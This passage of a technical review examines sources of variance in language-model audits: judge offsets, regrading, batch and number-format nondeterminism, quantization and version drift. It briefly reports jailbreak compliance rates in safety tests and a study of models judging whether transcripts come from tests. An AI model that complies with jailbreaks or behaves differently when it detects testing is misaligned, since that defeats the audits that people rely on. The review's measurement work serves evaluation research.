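Ten times as much grading with a single judge made no difference. On MindEval, where scenarios and outputs varied much less, the three methods that used several judges found the right winner every time.

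Rotation works even with one judge call per question, because the judges can take turns from one question to the next. It then costs no more than using a single judge, if the judges are similarly priced. The auditor should shuffle the questions first, or one judge might get all the questions on one topic.

These comparisons count only judge calls and ignore the compute needed to generate outputs. With five judge calls per question, rotation needs five outputs, while the all-judges method needs one. In an audit of long agent runs, generating an output may take far more compute than grading it. Like any nested design, rotation is also poor for diagnosing the sources of variation.

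Rotation cancels only each judge's average offset, and that offset can vary with the model being graded. On MT-Bench, GPT-5.2 scored Qwen's answers 1.04 points below the panel average and Claude's 0.71 points below. Gemini was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval, so an auditor can't measure a judge's offset on one test and subtract it from scores on another.

### Three judges on a safety benchmark

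Messing ran a similar analysis on the safety benchmark AILuminate, using 36 prompts and one response per prompt from each of four models. Messing excluded three refusals, leaving 141 stored responses. Three judge models labeled each response safe or unsafe, and Messing varied the wording of the grading prompt and repeated the gradings. Messing's framework, total evaluation error, borrows from survey research, where "total survey error" covers mistakes at every stage from the sample to the question wording.

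The judges' offsets accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and the item-by-judge interaction for another 16.7%. Differences among the items contributed 20.8%. Wording had almost no effect on average (under 0.5%), but the interaction between wording and judge contributed 12.4%, so a rewording that made one judge stricter might leave another unchanged or make it more lenient. The three judge-related terms made up 73% of the total, and their share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing dropped any one judge.

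Messing then projected the standard error for 360 possible designs, including these:

| Design | Cost | Change in standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 141 responses, one wording, one judge, one grading | 1× | baseline |
| Fewer responses, more judges | 1× | 9% lower |
| 141 responses, three wordings, three judges, one grading | 9× | 49% lower |
| 141 responses, five wordings, three judges, eight gradings | 120× | a further 5% lower |

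Most of the 49% comes from the judges. The published shares imply that using three judges with one wording would lower the standard error by a little under 40%, while using three wordings with one judge would lower it by a little under 20%. Repeating the gradings would lower it very little for the effort involved.

The priorities reverse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that Messing scored with an answer key. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, and the wording terms together for only 2.7%. An auditor should therefore use the budget for more questions first. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the allocation given by Messing's method. Once all 200 available questions are in use, averaging over several wordings helps. At larger budgets, it roughly halved the error compared with using one wording throughout.

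### What each design leaves mixed

In the MT-Bench experiment, Zhu and colleagues collected ten outputs per question but had each judge grade an output only once, so the residual includes both grader inconsistency and every interaction. In the AILuminate experiment, Messing repeated the gradings but treated each stored response as an item, so the 20.8% for items combines differences between prompts, differences between the four audited models and the randomness of their outputs.

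Regrading the same outputs can miss differences that appear when the model generates new ones. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested four versions of a model twice on the same 200 prompts, with sampling switched off. One retrained version's rate of unsafe responses was 3 percentage points above the baseline's in the first run and 5.5 points below it in the second. Regrading the second run's outputs five times had suggested that the judge's verdicts were repeatable, but it didn't reveal that the low unsafe rate wouldn't hold for another set of outputs.

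Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, repeated both steps. They asked three chatbots 120 questions about office documents, collected three rounds of responses and graded each round three times. A panel of three judges checked the responses against a list of 5,414 specific claims, and the majority verdict counted. The standard deviations of the overall score, in percentage points, were:

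| Chatbot | Between rounds of responses | Between gradings of one round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37 | 0.18 |

New responses contributed about three to nine times as much variance as new gradings. The figures in the first column come from only three rounds per chatbot, so they could easily be off by a factor of two. Shaik and colleagues also collected the responses through public web interfaces over more than six weeks, so that column may include the effects of provider updates.

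The analysis measures how inconsistent the panel is as a whole, not how much its judges disagree with each other. Panels of two judges reached the full panel's verdict on only 78% to 89% of claims, partly because Gemini was stricter than the others. Each judge voted three times on each of three responses, so the individual votes would be enough to separate all the sources of variation.

The full model for such data is the measurement-theory model with the interaction split into the judge's leniency on a whole prompt and the judge's reaction to a single output. Estimating all its terms requires at least two outputs per prompt and two judges who each grade every output twice, for a total of eight gradings per prompt.

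An auditor could use such an experiment to decide how to address the sources of variance that the other designs cannot separate. If the residual of 0.564 for GPT-5.2 were mostly regrading noise, grading every answer twice would nearly halve it. If it came from judges reacting differently to particular answers, regrading would not reduce it, and the auditor would need more judges or a clearer rubric. For the AILuminate responses, the auditor would learn how much of the item variance comes from random outputs, which is the part that matters when two audits share a prompt list.

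In tests that involve conversation, even the full model doesn't separate the agent's variation from the simulated user's. In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) had simulated callers talk to voice agents, and had to regenerate 12% of the conversations because of errors by the caller. An auditor who didn't check for these errors would attribute some of them to the agent.

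Regrading can also fail for a technical reason. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had each of nine judges grade responses three times and found that 99.8% of the repeats were initially exact copies. The service relaying the requests had stored each judge's first reply and returned it, so the judges appeared perfectly consistent. Anand caught this only because the records included an identifier for each reply.

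### Leniency toward one model

Having one judge grade outputs from a model's old and new versions together cancels the judge's offset, but not any extra leniency the judge shows toward one version. Testing more prompts or sampling more outputs will not reduce that leniency.

Anand measured this interaction across 42 systems, made by combining 14 models with three prompt configurations. The judges scored responses from 0 to 5 on four sets of questions. If $\sigma^2_{sj}$ is the variance of the system-by-judge interaction, the smallest difference that one judge can reliably detect between two systems, even with unlimited questions, is about

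$$1.96\sqrt{2\sigma^2_{sj}}.$$

This was between 0.40 and 1.09 points, depending on the questions. Two versions of one model are probably more alike than these systems were, so the limit for detecting a change should be lower, but Anand's data don't show by how much.

Changing the judges' task can reduce this problem without adding judges. On identical MT-Bench questions, using the benchmark's own instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers lowered the number of judges needed for reliable comparisons from 18 to 3. Asking which of two answers was better nearly eliminated the interaction, and one judge was then enough. However, answers won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second, so the auditor has to run each comparison in both orders.

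On a summarization task, the interaction was larger for human graders than for judge models. It was 0.07 to 0.13 times as large as the real differences between systems for judge models, 0.34 times for experts and 0.67 times for crowdworkers. These figures cover one dimension of one old dataset, and Anand warns that the comparison probably makes the judge models look better than they are.

Favoritism toward related models explains little of the interaction, between 0.8% and 4.8% in Anand's data. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result when six models each judged whether transcripts from all six came from a test or from ordinary use. Every judge, Claude or not, rated the ordinary transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. This agreement suggests that the pattern comes from the transcripts, though the judges could also share a bias.

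### Why the published shares differ

| Study | What the percentages divide | Judges' offsets | Judge interactions | Questions or texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, MT-Bench | One score | 18–29% | Part of a 35–50% residual | 24–39% |
| Zhu and colleagues, MT-Bench | Average of 80 questions, one judge | 95–97% | Part of a 2–3% residual | 1–2% |
| Messing, AILuminate | Average of 141 responses, three judges | 43.8% | 29.1% | 20.8% |
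| *Same Text, Different Numbers*, earnings calls | One score | About a third | Nearly a third, with regrading noise | 34.4% |

Much of the spread arises because the percentages are shares of different variances. The AILuminate percentages, like those in the second row for MT-Bench, are shares of the variance in an average. In AILuminate, the judges' offsets account for 43.8% of that variance, but if we undo the averaging with Messing's formula, they account for roughly 1% of the variance in a single verdict.

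The studies also differ in the number of judges, since Messing's 43.8% is for three and the 95–97% is for one. With one judge and one wording, the judge-related terms on AILuminate would rise from 73% to roughly 90%, close to the MT-Bench figure, so the two studies agree better than they appear to from their headline numbers.

The rating scale affects whether a judge's strictness counts as an offset or an interaction. On a 10-point scale, a lenient judge can add a point to almost every answer, which is an offset. With safe/unsafe verdicts, the same judge changes only the borderline cases, so most of the leniency counts as an interaction. The item-by-judge component in a single AILuminate verdict is about 50 times the offset component. On MT-Bench, even the whole residual is only about twice the offset component.

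Judges disagree less when cases are clear. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) found that judge identity explained 43.8% of the variance in scores for summaries but only 0.6% for translations. For earnings calls, 74% of the variance in sentiment scores came from the calls themselves, compared with an average of 34.4% across all measures. On AILuminate, the disagreement was concentrated in the few responses that weren't clearly safe, so a benchmark with more borderline cases would give different shares of variance.

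Whether judges are treated as fixed or random changes the shares of the total, even when the data are the same. Messing's total includes a judge term even when all three judges take part, whereas Zhu and colleagues' judge term drops to zero with the full panel. Removing the judge term from Messing's total would raise the items' share from 20.8% to 37%.

The shares also depend on which judges and prompts the researcher includes. Anand's nine judges included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one. Reliable comparisons on MT-Bench required an estimated 25 judges when the analysis included all nine, but only five when it included just the six current ones. Messing excluded one of five MMLU prompt wordings, which didn't tell models to answer with a letter and had led to many cut-off responses. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the wording share from 2.7% to 70%.

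A component's share of the variance can rise while the component shrinks. Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, scored what chatbots wrote about 20 brands in eight languages. Excluding English cut the brand component by almost half, but total variance fell by 65%, so the brands' share rose from 1.46% to 2.23%. An auditor therefore can't safely plan an audit using percentages from another study. Messing recommends a small pilot with the judges and prompts that the auditor intends to use.

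### A check from classrooms

These studies all find large differences between judges on at least some tasks, but judges that differ little can still grade inaccurately. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models, each given several prompts, rate transcripts of elementary school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. They compared the ratings with how much the teachers' students had learned, and divided the squared error among the lessons, aspects of teaching, models and prompts.

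The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the error. Much of the rest may be noise, because student gains are a rough measure of any one lesson. But the models agreed with one another more than with expert raters, and combining several models worsened the match with student learning.

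## The same weights run on different machines

Setting the temperature to zero switches off sampling, but the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested varied just as much at zero as at higher temperatures. The cause was numerical nondeterminism. An auditor who has a model's weights can isolate this effect by keeping the weights, prompts and grader fixed and changing only the machine, its load or its arithmetic.

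### How other users change an answer

Because computers round, the order of addition can change a sum, sometimes by far more than the last digit. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example in ordinary computer arithmetic:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

Shuffling a list of eight numbers whose true sum is zero produced 102 different totals.

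A language model computes a huge number of such sums for every token. According to Thinking Machines Lab, repeating one matrix multiplication on a graphics chip (GPU) gives the same result to the last bit every time. The lab therefore rejects, for language models, the common explanation that the order of addition changes because a GPU does many additions in parallel and combines them in whatever order they finish.

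The order of addition changes with the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. When the batch is small, the software may split one long sum across several of the chip's cores to keep them from sitting idle, then add the partial results at the end. When the batch is large, each core can do a whole sum by itself. Grouping the same numbers differently changes the rounding.

Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. If the provider replayed exactly the same traffic, it would get the same answers. Users can't see the traffic, so the answers seem to them to vary at random.

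A computation is batch-invariant if a request's output is the same to the last bit whatever else is in the batch. To achieve this, engineers can rewrite the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, so that they always add numbers in the same order. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that rewriting the kernels isn't enough, because the serving software also chooses between kernels according to the batch.

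Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, in Feynman's birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab used batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

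The first batch-invariant kernels were slow. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the new kernels and 42 seconds after an improvement to one of them. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that throughput fell by 56% when one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a reproducible answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels.

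The slowdown has since shrunk. Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels and hold constant only the choices that depend on the batch. Their system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs. An auditor who hosts a model can therefore remove batch effects with a fairly small slowdown. The outputs still match only within one setup, so spreading the model over a different number of GPUs may change the text.

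### How far the scores move

Most changes in the text don't change the verdict. Xin and colleagues gave two models 1,319 math word problems under three levels of server load, using standard software at temperature zero. Qwen3-30B's text changed on 790 problems, but its final answer changed on only 33, and its accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the text changed on 484 problems and the answer on 16.

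Scores vary more when a model reasons at length and the test has few problems. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero on 12 setups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. They repeated this in three number formats. BF16, the common choice, keeps 7 binary digits after the leading 1, FP16 keeps 10 and FP32 keeps 23. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points. AIME'24 has 30 competition problems and MATH500 has 500.

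| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.9 |

The 9.2 points amount to fewer than three problems out of 30, but sampling would produce about as much variation. If the average of $p(1-p)$ over the problems were 0.15, a single sampled run would have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.15/30}$, or 7.1 points. An auditor who chooses temperature zero to get a stable score may therefore get no more stability on a test like this one, and can't detect the variation from a single run.

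Yuan and colleagues argue that rounding also adds variance to evaluations that use sampling. For the first model in the table, the average of 16 sampled runs on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across setups in BF16. But by the same rough calculation, sampling alone would produce about 1.8 points. With 64 runs, the standard deviation was smaller in BF16 (0.4 points) than in FP32 (0.7). It seems more likely that rounding mostly changes which outputs an auditor draws, and that averaging over several outputs reduces the effect of both kinds of randomness.

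*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16 on the same hardware to measure how close the top two tokens are when rounding switches them. One small model gave different texts in the two formats for 59 of 100 math problems. Where the texts first differed, the median gap between the top two tokens' raw scores was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the tokens were exactly tied. At comparable points in the texts that agreed, the median gap was 5.9.

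A changed token affects the verdict more on some tasks than on others. Switching between the two formats changed whether Qwen2.5-3B's answer was right on 19% of math problems. On a programming test, the model's text differed for 74% of the problems, but its code got the same pass or fail result on 97.6%.

Batching seems to have a small effect on refusals. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, sent the same prompts to three small models in batches of different sizes. An automatic scorer recorded a changed safety label in 0.51% of cases. Kadadekar read 63 candidate cases and found that only 17 were real changes in behavior, which lowers the estimate to about 0.16%. In most of the others, the scorer had failed to recognize a reworded refusal. Across 15 models, the uncorrected rate ranged from zero to 2.4%.

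Kadadekar then reran 55 of the suspect cases on one machine. Labels changed in 22 cases with standard kernels and in none with batch-invariant kernels. An auditor who hosts the model can use the same test to check whether batching caused a particular disagreement.

### A fairness audit with only the computation changed

In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) tested whether such differences can reverse an audit's conclusion. They held the model, the records, the decision threshold and the audit code fixed. Their models included two open language models, with 4 and 24 billion parameters, and several small statistical models. Each model scored records from four public datasets, on income, employment, mortgage applications and hospital readmission, and a program selected every record that scored above the threshold. No judge model or human rater was involved, so only the computation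 could change a decision.

In the first part of the study, Zhang and Chu changed only the arithmetic, not the stored weights. Strict FP32 gave the same result as a more precise reference for all 204,204 of the 4B model's decisions on three different GPUs. TF32, a faster mode that rounds numbers before multiplying them, changed 41 decisions on one GPU and 39 on another. The reported overlap implies that about 22 records changed on both, so which people were affected depended partly on the machine. All the changed decisions were close to the threshold.

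None of these arithmetic changes altered an audit verdict under the tests that Zhang and Chu had specified in advance, which didn't use survey weights. When they added these weights, which make a sample of census records represent the whole population, TF32 changed one verdict. The gap between men and women had been 0.04999, so close to the limit of 0.05 that a tiny change from almost any source could have changed the verdict, and TF32 moved it just over.

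The second part tested formats that companies use to save money, including FP8, which stores weights and intermediate results in 8 bits. These setups also used different serving software or kernels, so the results describe each configuration as a whole. FP8 serving changed 3,654 of the 4B model's decisions, about 90 times as many as TF32.

The clearest change in a verdict came from the 24B model, which predicted who was employed from 20,000 census records. Under FP8 it selected 54% of people instead of 45%. The audit compared men and women on two measures, each with a limit of 0.05. The demographic-parity gap is the difference between the groups' selection rates. The equalized-odds gap is the larger of two differences, one in the share of employed people selected and one in the share of other people selected. The strict FP32 reference failed on both measures, and FP8 passed on both. Zhang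 and Chu then repeated the comparison in two other ways:

| Comparison | Demographic-parity gap, FP32 → FP8 | Equalized-odds gap, FP32 → FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 0.0567 → 0.0417 | 0.0515 → 0.0394 |
| Same number of people selected | 0.0567 → 0.0541 | 0.0515 → 0.0481 |
| Original threshold, with survey weights | 0.0550 → 0.0478 | 0.0353 → 0.0271 |

When both versions selected the same number of people, FP8 failed on demographic parity. With survey weights, the reference already passed on equalized odds. Of the six changes in the table, only the first in the top row has a 95% interval that excludes zero. The reference's sampling intervals, 0.043 to 0.070 and 0.033 to 0.070, both contained the limit, so a different sample of people could have reversed either verdict on the same machine. Zhang and Chu conclude that the audit's result depends on the configuration, but say they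 haven't shown that FP8 is fairer.

FP8 mostly raised the scores. Of the 2,156 decisions it changed, 2,044 were new selections. Every rerun with FP8 also returned exactly the same scores. FP8 therefore introduced an offset rather than randomness, and only a comparison with another configuration would have revealed it.

When a change of configuration flipped a pass/fail verdict at the thresholds fixed in advance, the verdict's sampling interval always contained the threshold. An auditor who reported those intervals would already have marked the verdicts as unsettled. But a company could still pick the configuration in which its model passes. Zhang and Chu recommend that the auditor, not the company, list the acceptable configurations before scoring and report the range of results across them.

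### Compressed copies

Quantization stores weights in fewer bits, which changes their values. It is therefore a change to the served configuration, not numerical nondeterminism, though an auditor who sees only the model's name can't tell the two apart.

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared three small chat models with their 8-bit and 4-bit copies. In one test, Kaya forced each reply to begin with a few words of compliance, and a judge model labelled the rest as harmful or not. Switching to the 8-bit copies changed the label on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes went both ways, and the rate of harmful replies moved by no more than 1.2 percentage points. A changed label on one prompt is therefore poor evidence that quantization made a model less safe.

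Some 4-bit copies changed the compliance rate. On 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, Llama 3.2 3B complied 45.0% of the time in its original form and 34.8% in 4 bits. In the forced-start test, Qwen2.5-3B's rate rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Another popular 4-bit format changed neither model's rate, so describing a copy only as "4-bit" omits a detail that can affect the result.

The grader can distort such comparisons. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) show in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* that a grader with the same error rates on both versions can shrink a real difference but can't create or reverse one. A grader whose error rates change with compression can create or reverse a difference, for instance if the compressed model words its refusals in a way the grader misses. In their data, a keyword detector recorded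 a 4.7-point fall in refusals after 4-bit compression. After correction against human labels, the fall was 3.6 points, and harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points.

Abbas and colleagues also found that a common 8-bit method rounds differently depending on which items share a batch. Rearranging the batch changed 57% to 119% as many answers as compression did. If an auditor batches items differently in the two runs, some changes that seem to come from compression will come from batching.

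The effect of compression can also depend on the kind of prompt. *QuantiBias* (2026) found that compressed versions of Qwen3.6-27B kept nearly the same refusal and multiple-choice bias scores, but their open-ended answers became much more biased. An audit with only short questions would have missed this.

### When the machine matters

Suppose the two auditors with 24 and 36 failures had run the same weights in the same number format, with only the batches differing. At Kadadekar's corrected rate, batching would change less than one of their 200 verdicts. Even for the most fragile of the 15 models, it would change about five, probably not all in the same direction. Neither would explain the gap of 12 failures. A 4-bit copy could explain it, since Llama 3.2 3B's rate moved by 10 points. The auditors should compare number formats before batches.

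Batch effects matter when a score is very close to a pass mark, when the audit is used to decide something about individual people, when a model reasons for thousands of tokens on a short test, or when an auditor needs to reproduce a logged output word for word. An auditor can safely ignore them if the outputs are short, most verdicts are clear-cut and the auditor averages over several outputs per prompt.

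Auditors of closed models can't run most of these experiments, because the provider chooses the hardware, the batch and the number format. They often can't turn off sampling either, and may not realize it is still on. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, accepts a temperature setting for OpenAI's reasoning models even though it has no effect. An auditor who relies on that setting could mistake ordinary sampling for rounding error.

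Some providers return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its top tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" repeatedly over two weeks and found that these values fluctuated between identical requests. The model computes the probabilities before it draws a token, so sampling can't explain the fluctuation. The cause could be batching or the use of different GPUs. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities.

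For most closed models, rounding error is mixed in with the rest of the output variance. The auditor can get sound error bars without separating them, because repeated outputs contain both. Requests should be sent at both busy and quiet times, since a single burst may cover only one level of load. A lasting change of number format is harder to recognize, because from outside it can look the same as new weights, a switch to another host or a hardware fault.

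## Deployed models observed over time

An auditor of a closed model can't choose its number format or control its batches, but can send the same prompts to the same model name on different dates and compare the results. This longitudinal design is the usual way to look for version drift. Its weakness is that many other things may have changed between the dates.

When an audit of a deployed model is repeated, the served configuration and server load may have changed, and the model's outputs are randomly sampled again. Changes on the auditor's side are easier to overlook. The software that sends the requests may have new defaults, a human grader may have left, or another provider may have updated the judge model.

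| What may differ between the dates | What the auditor can do about it |
|---|---|
| The model's random draws | Repeat each prompt several times on each date |
| The auditor's own requests and software | Log every request in full, and run a fixed open model through the same software |
| The grader | Store the outputs and grade both sets together |
| The served configuration | Attribute to it whatever the first three rows don't explain |

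Even then, the auditor can't tell which part of the served configuration changed.

### The dispute over GPT-4

By the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had become worse, but OpenAI denied having degraded it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI offered both snapshots under separate names, so the dispute was about whether GPT-4 had lost any ability, not whether it had changed.

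In one test, GPT-4 had to identify whether a number was prime. In the first version of the paper, its accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March snapshot classified nearly all of them as prime and the June snapshot nearly all as composite. They concluded that both snapshots were guessing and that only the usual guess had changed.

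Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their test. In the October 2023 version of the paper, accuracy falls from 84.0% to 51.1%, a drop of 33 points instead of the earlier 95. The June score is about what a model would get by giving the same answer every time.

The March score of 84.0% may not reflect a real ability to tell primes from composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with a factor below 30, but Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About two thirds of those composites are even or end in 5. A model that called these composite and everything else prime would score about 84% on the revised test. The score alone doesn't show whether the March snapshot worked that way.

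The two teams even read the same answer differently. When asked whether 19,997 is prime, the March snapshot listed the primes it needed to check, stated that none divided the number, and correctly concluded that it was prime. Chen and colleagues present this as correct step-by-step reasoning, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the model never did any of the divisions.

Both teams agree that the June snapshot had stopped writing out steps, although the prompt asked for them. Its average answer was 4 characters long, down from 638.

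In the second disputed test, the models wrote code for 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site that runs submitted programs against its own tests. The June snapshots tended to wrap their code in formatting marks, which made it fail when submitted unchanged. In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues also scored the code with the extra text removed:

| Share of answers that passed | March | June |
|---|---|---|
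| GPT-4, answer as received | 52% | 10% |
| GPT-4, code only | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, answer as received | 22% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5, code only | 46% | 48% |

Changing the scoring rule changes GPT-4's result from a 42-point fall to an 18-point rise. The rise is only nine problems, so it is weak evidence of improvement, but the table contains no evidence that the model had become worse at programming.

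More generally, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the scoring confused behavior with capability. By their account, a model gets its capabilities from its initial training, which is long and expensive and which developers don't repeat. Developers then regularly adjust its behavior through fine-tuning, which is much cheaper. A change in format or other behavior can therefore look like a lost capability when the model still has it. In a talk that October, they added that users needed slightly different prompts to elicit the capability.

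Chen and colleagues reply that the instruction was to give "the code only", and that the extra marks would break any program that ran the answers directly. Each side is right about a different claim. An auditor has to decide before grading whether the rule covers the format or only the content, because afterwards it is tempting to choose the reading that makes the drift look larger.

The code test therefore showed both real drift and a grading artefact, because GPT-4 had changed how it presented code and the strict scoring rule made that change look like a collapse in ability. Such an artefact can also make the newer version look better. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 in an agent that answers questions from Wikipedia, its score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In one March example, the model had found the right answer, but the agent's software couldn't read the format. Auditors who store their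 outputs can score them again under a second rule to check whether the change remains.

The researchers also tested the model on 100 sensitive questions that it shouldn't answer directly. They labeled the answers by hand, so these results don't depend on a program reading the format. GPT-4 answered 21% of the questions in March and 5% in June. With a well-known jailbreak prompt added, the rate fell from 78% to 31%. The newer snapshot therefore refused more often in these tests, which are the closest in the paper to a safety audit.

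Chen and colleagues also measured how much randomness alone would change the answers to a survey of 1,506 opinion questions. The March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 gave different opinions on 27% of the questions. Two runs of the March snapshot disagreed on 2.8%, and two runs of the June snapshot disagreed on 7.0%. If the snapshots had been identical, we would expect about 5% disagreement, so roughly 22 percentage points reflect a real difference between them. This check requires one extra run per version, and many later studies omit it.

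The paper did not claim an overall decline. Zou, who co-wrote it, told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it is very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse. The programmer Willison (2023) also doubted the decline, but thought the lack of release notes might be the more important issue.

### When the judge changes as well

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that newer versions of a judge model may grade differently, making evaluations inconsistent over time. To measure this effect, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three open models score the same stored research proposals. They fixed the weights of every version, so they knew exactly when the judge had changed.

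The new version of Qwen was more lenient than the old one by about a third of a standard deviation. The new version of Gemma was stricter on a specially built set of test proposals, but on the wider pool the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score, although it wrote a specific justification for each one. If a team had used the scores to select the top 30% of proposals, switching to the new Mistral would have replaced 59% of its choices.

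Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If the new judge is uniformly stricter or more lenient, the auditor can adjust its scores. If it ranks the outputs differently, no adjustment of the old scores will recover the new ranking, so the auditor has to grade the old outputs again. If it gives nearly every output the same score, the auditor shouldn't use it. The auditor can't tell which of these has happened from the average score alone.

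They estimate that about 200 gradings of an anchor set are enough to find out. The anchors have to resemble the outputs in the audit, because the Mistral version that failed on proposals could still tell good code reviews from bad ones.

In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), the anchors also have human labels, and the current judge regrades them while it scores the live system. A change in the live system can't affect the anchors, so if the judge's anchor grades move away from the human labels, the judge must have changed. If the live scores fall but the anchor grades stay the same, the system is the more likely cause.

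Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, and the method identified the change of judge in all 60 runs. When Li instead gave the judge a stricter grading prompt, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative is to run a new significance test on recent scores after every observation. Because each test is another chance to mistake noise for a change, this approach raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

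When the live scores and the anchor scores change at about the same time, the method attributes the change to the judge, because scores from a changed judge are no longer reliable evidence about the system. If the provider had also made the audited model worse that week, the auditor would find out only by grading old and new outputs again with one judge.

### What a dated name refers to

Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots that they assumed were fixed. Ristea and Mavroudis tested a version of that assumption by recording OpenAI's `system_fingerprint`, a code returned with each reply that identifies the backend configuration. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, they sent 69,600 requests to six model names, in batches of 100. They kept the prompt, seed, account and internet address the same and the temperature at zero.

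| Model name | Distinct fingerprints | Share of the most common one |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | 37 | 18.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 77 | 14.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 129 | 10.2% |
| `gpt-4o` | 137 | 10.4% |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 163 | 8.4% |
| `gpt-4.1` | 223 | 7.2% |

Even for the most stable model name, two requests picked at random from the two months would share a fingerprint less than a fifth of the time. The fingerprints are still informative, since the alias `gpt-4o` shared 121 of them with the August 2024 snapshot, which OpenAI says it points to, and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots.

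The survey is good evidence that a model with a dated name can be served in more than one configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis recorded only the fingerprints and didn't compare the replies, so the survey isn't evidence that the models behaved differently. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what a fingerprint covers. A new one might mean different weights, or only a different type of server that rounds numbers slightly differently. The published counts pool all the dates, so they don't show how many configurations an auditor would encounter in a single afternoon.

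Ristea and Mavroudis use the survey to argue for a property they call referential stability. Let $r(i;c)$ be the configuration that a user reaches through the name $i$ in circumstances $c$, such as a particular date, region and account. The name is stable over a set of circumstances $C$ if

$$r(i;c) = s \quad \text{for every } c \in C,$$

where $s$ is one configuration. They call a name unstable only if it leads to "materially different" configurations. By that standard, the fingerprints alone don't prove instability, since some or all of the differences might be immaterial. They do show that a user can't rely on the fingerprint to establish stability.

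Under this definition, a claim about a model can fail in two ways. Suppose an auditor reports that a model fails on 12% of prompts. The auditor is claiming that some configuration failed at that rate and that people who use the same model name now reach that configuration. If the auditor miscounted, the first claim is false. If the provider has since changed the system, the 12% may be correct, but nobody can identify the system it describes. Ristea and Mavroudis call such a claim unbound.

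Regulators also encounter claims that aren't tied to a specific model version. In late December 2025, there were reports that xAI's Grok could generate sexualized images of minors. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remained unclear which version had produced the images and which version xAI had deployed as a fix.

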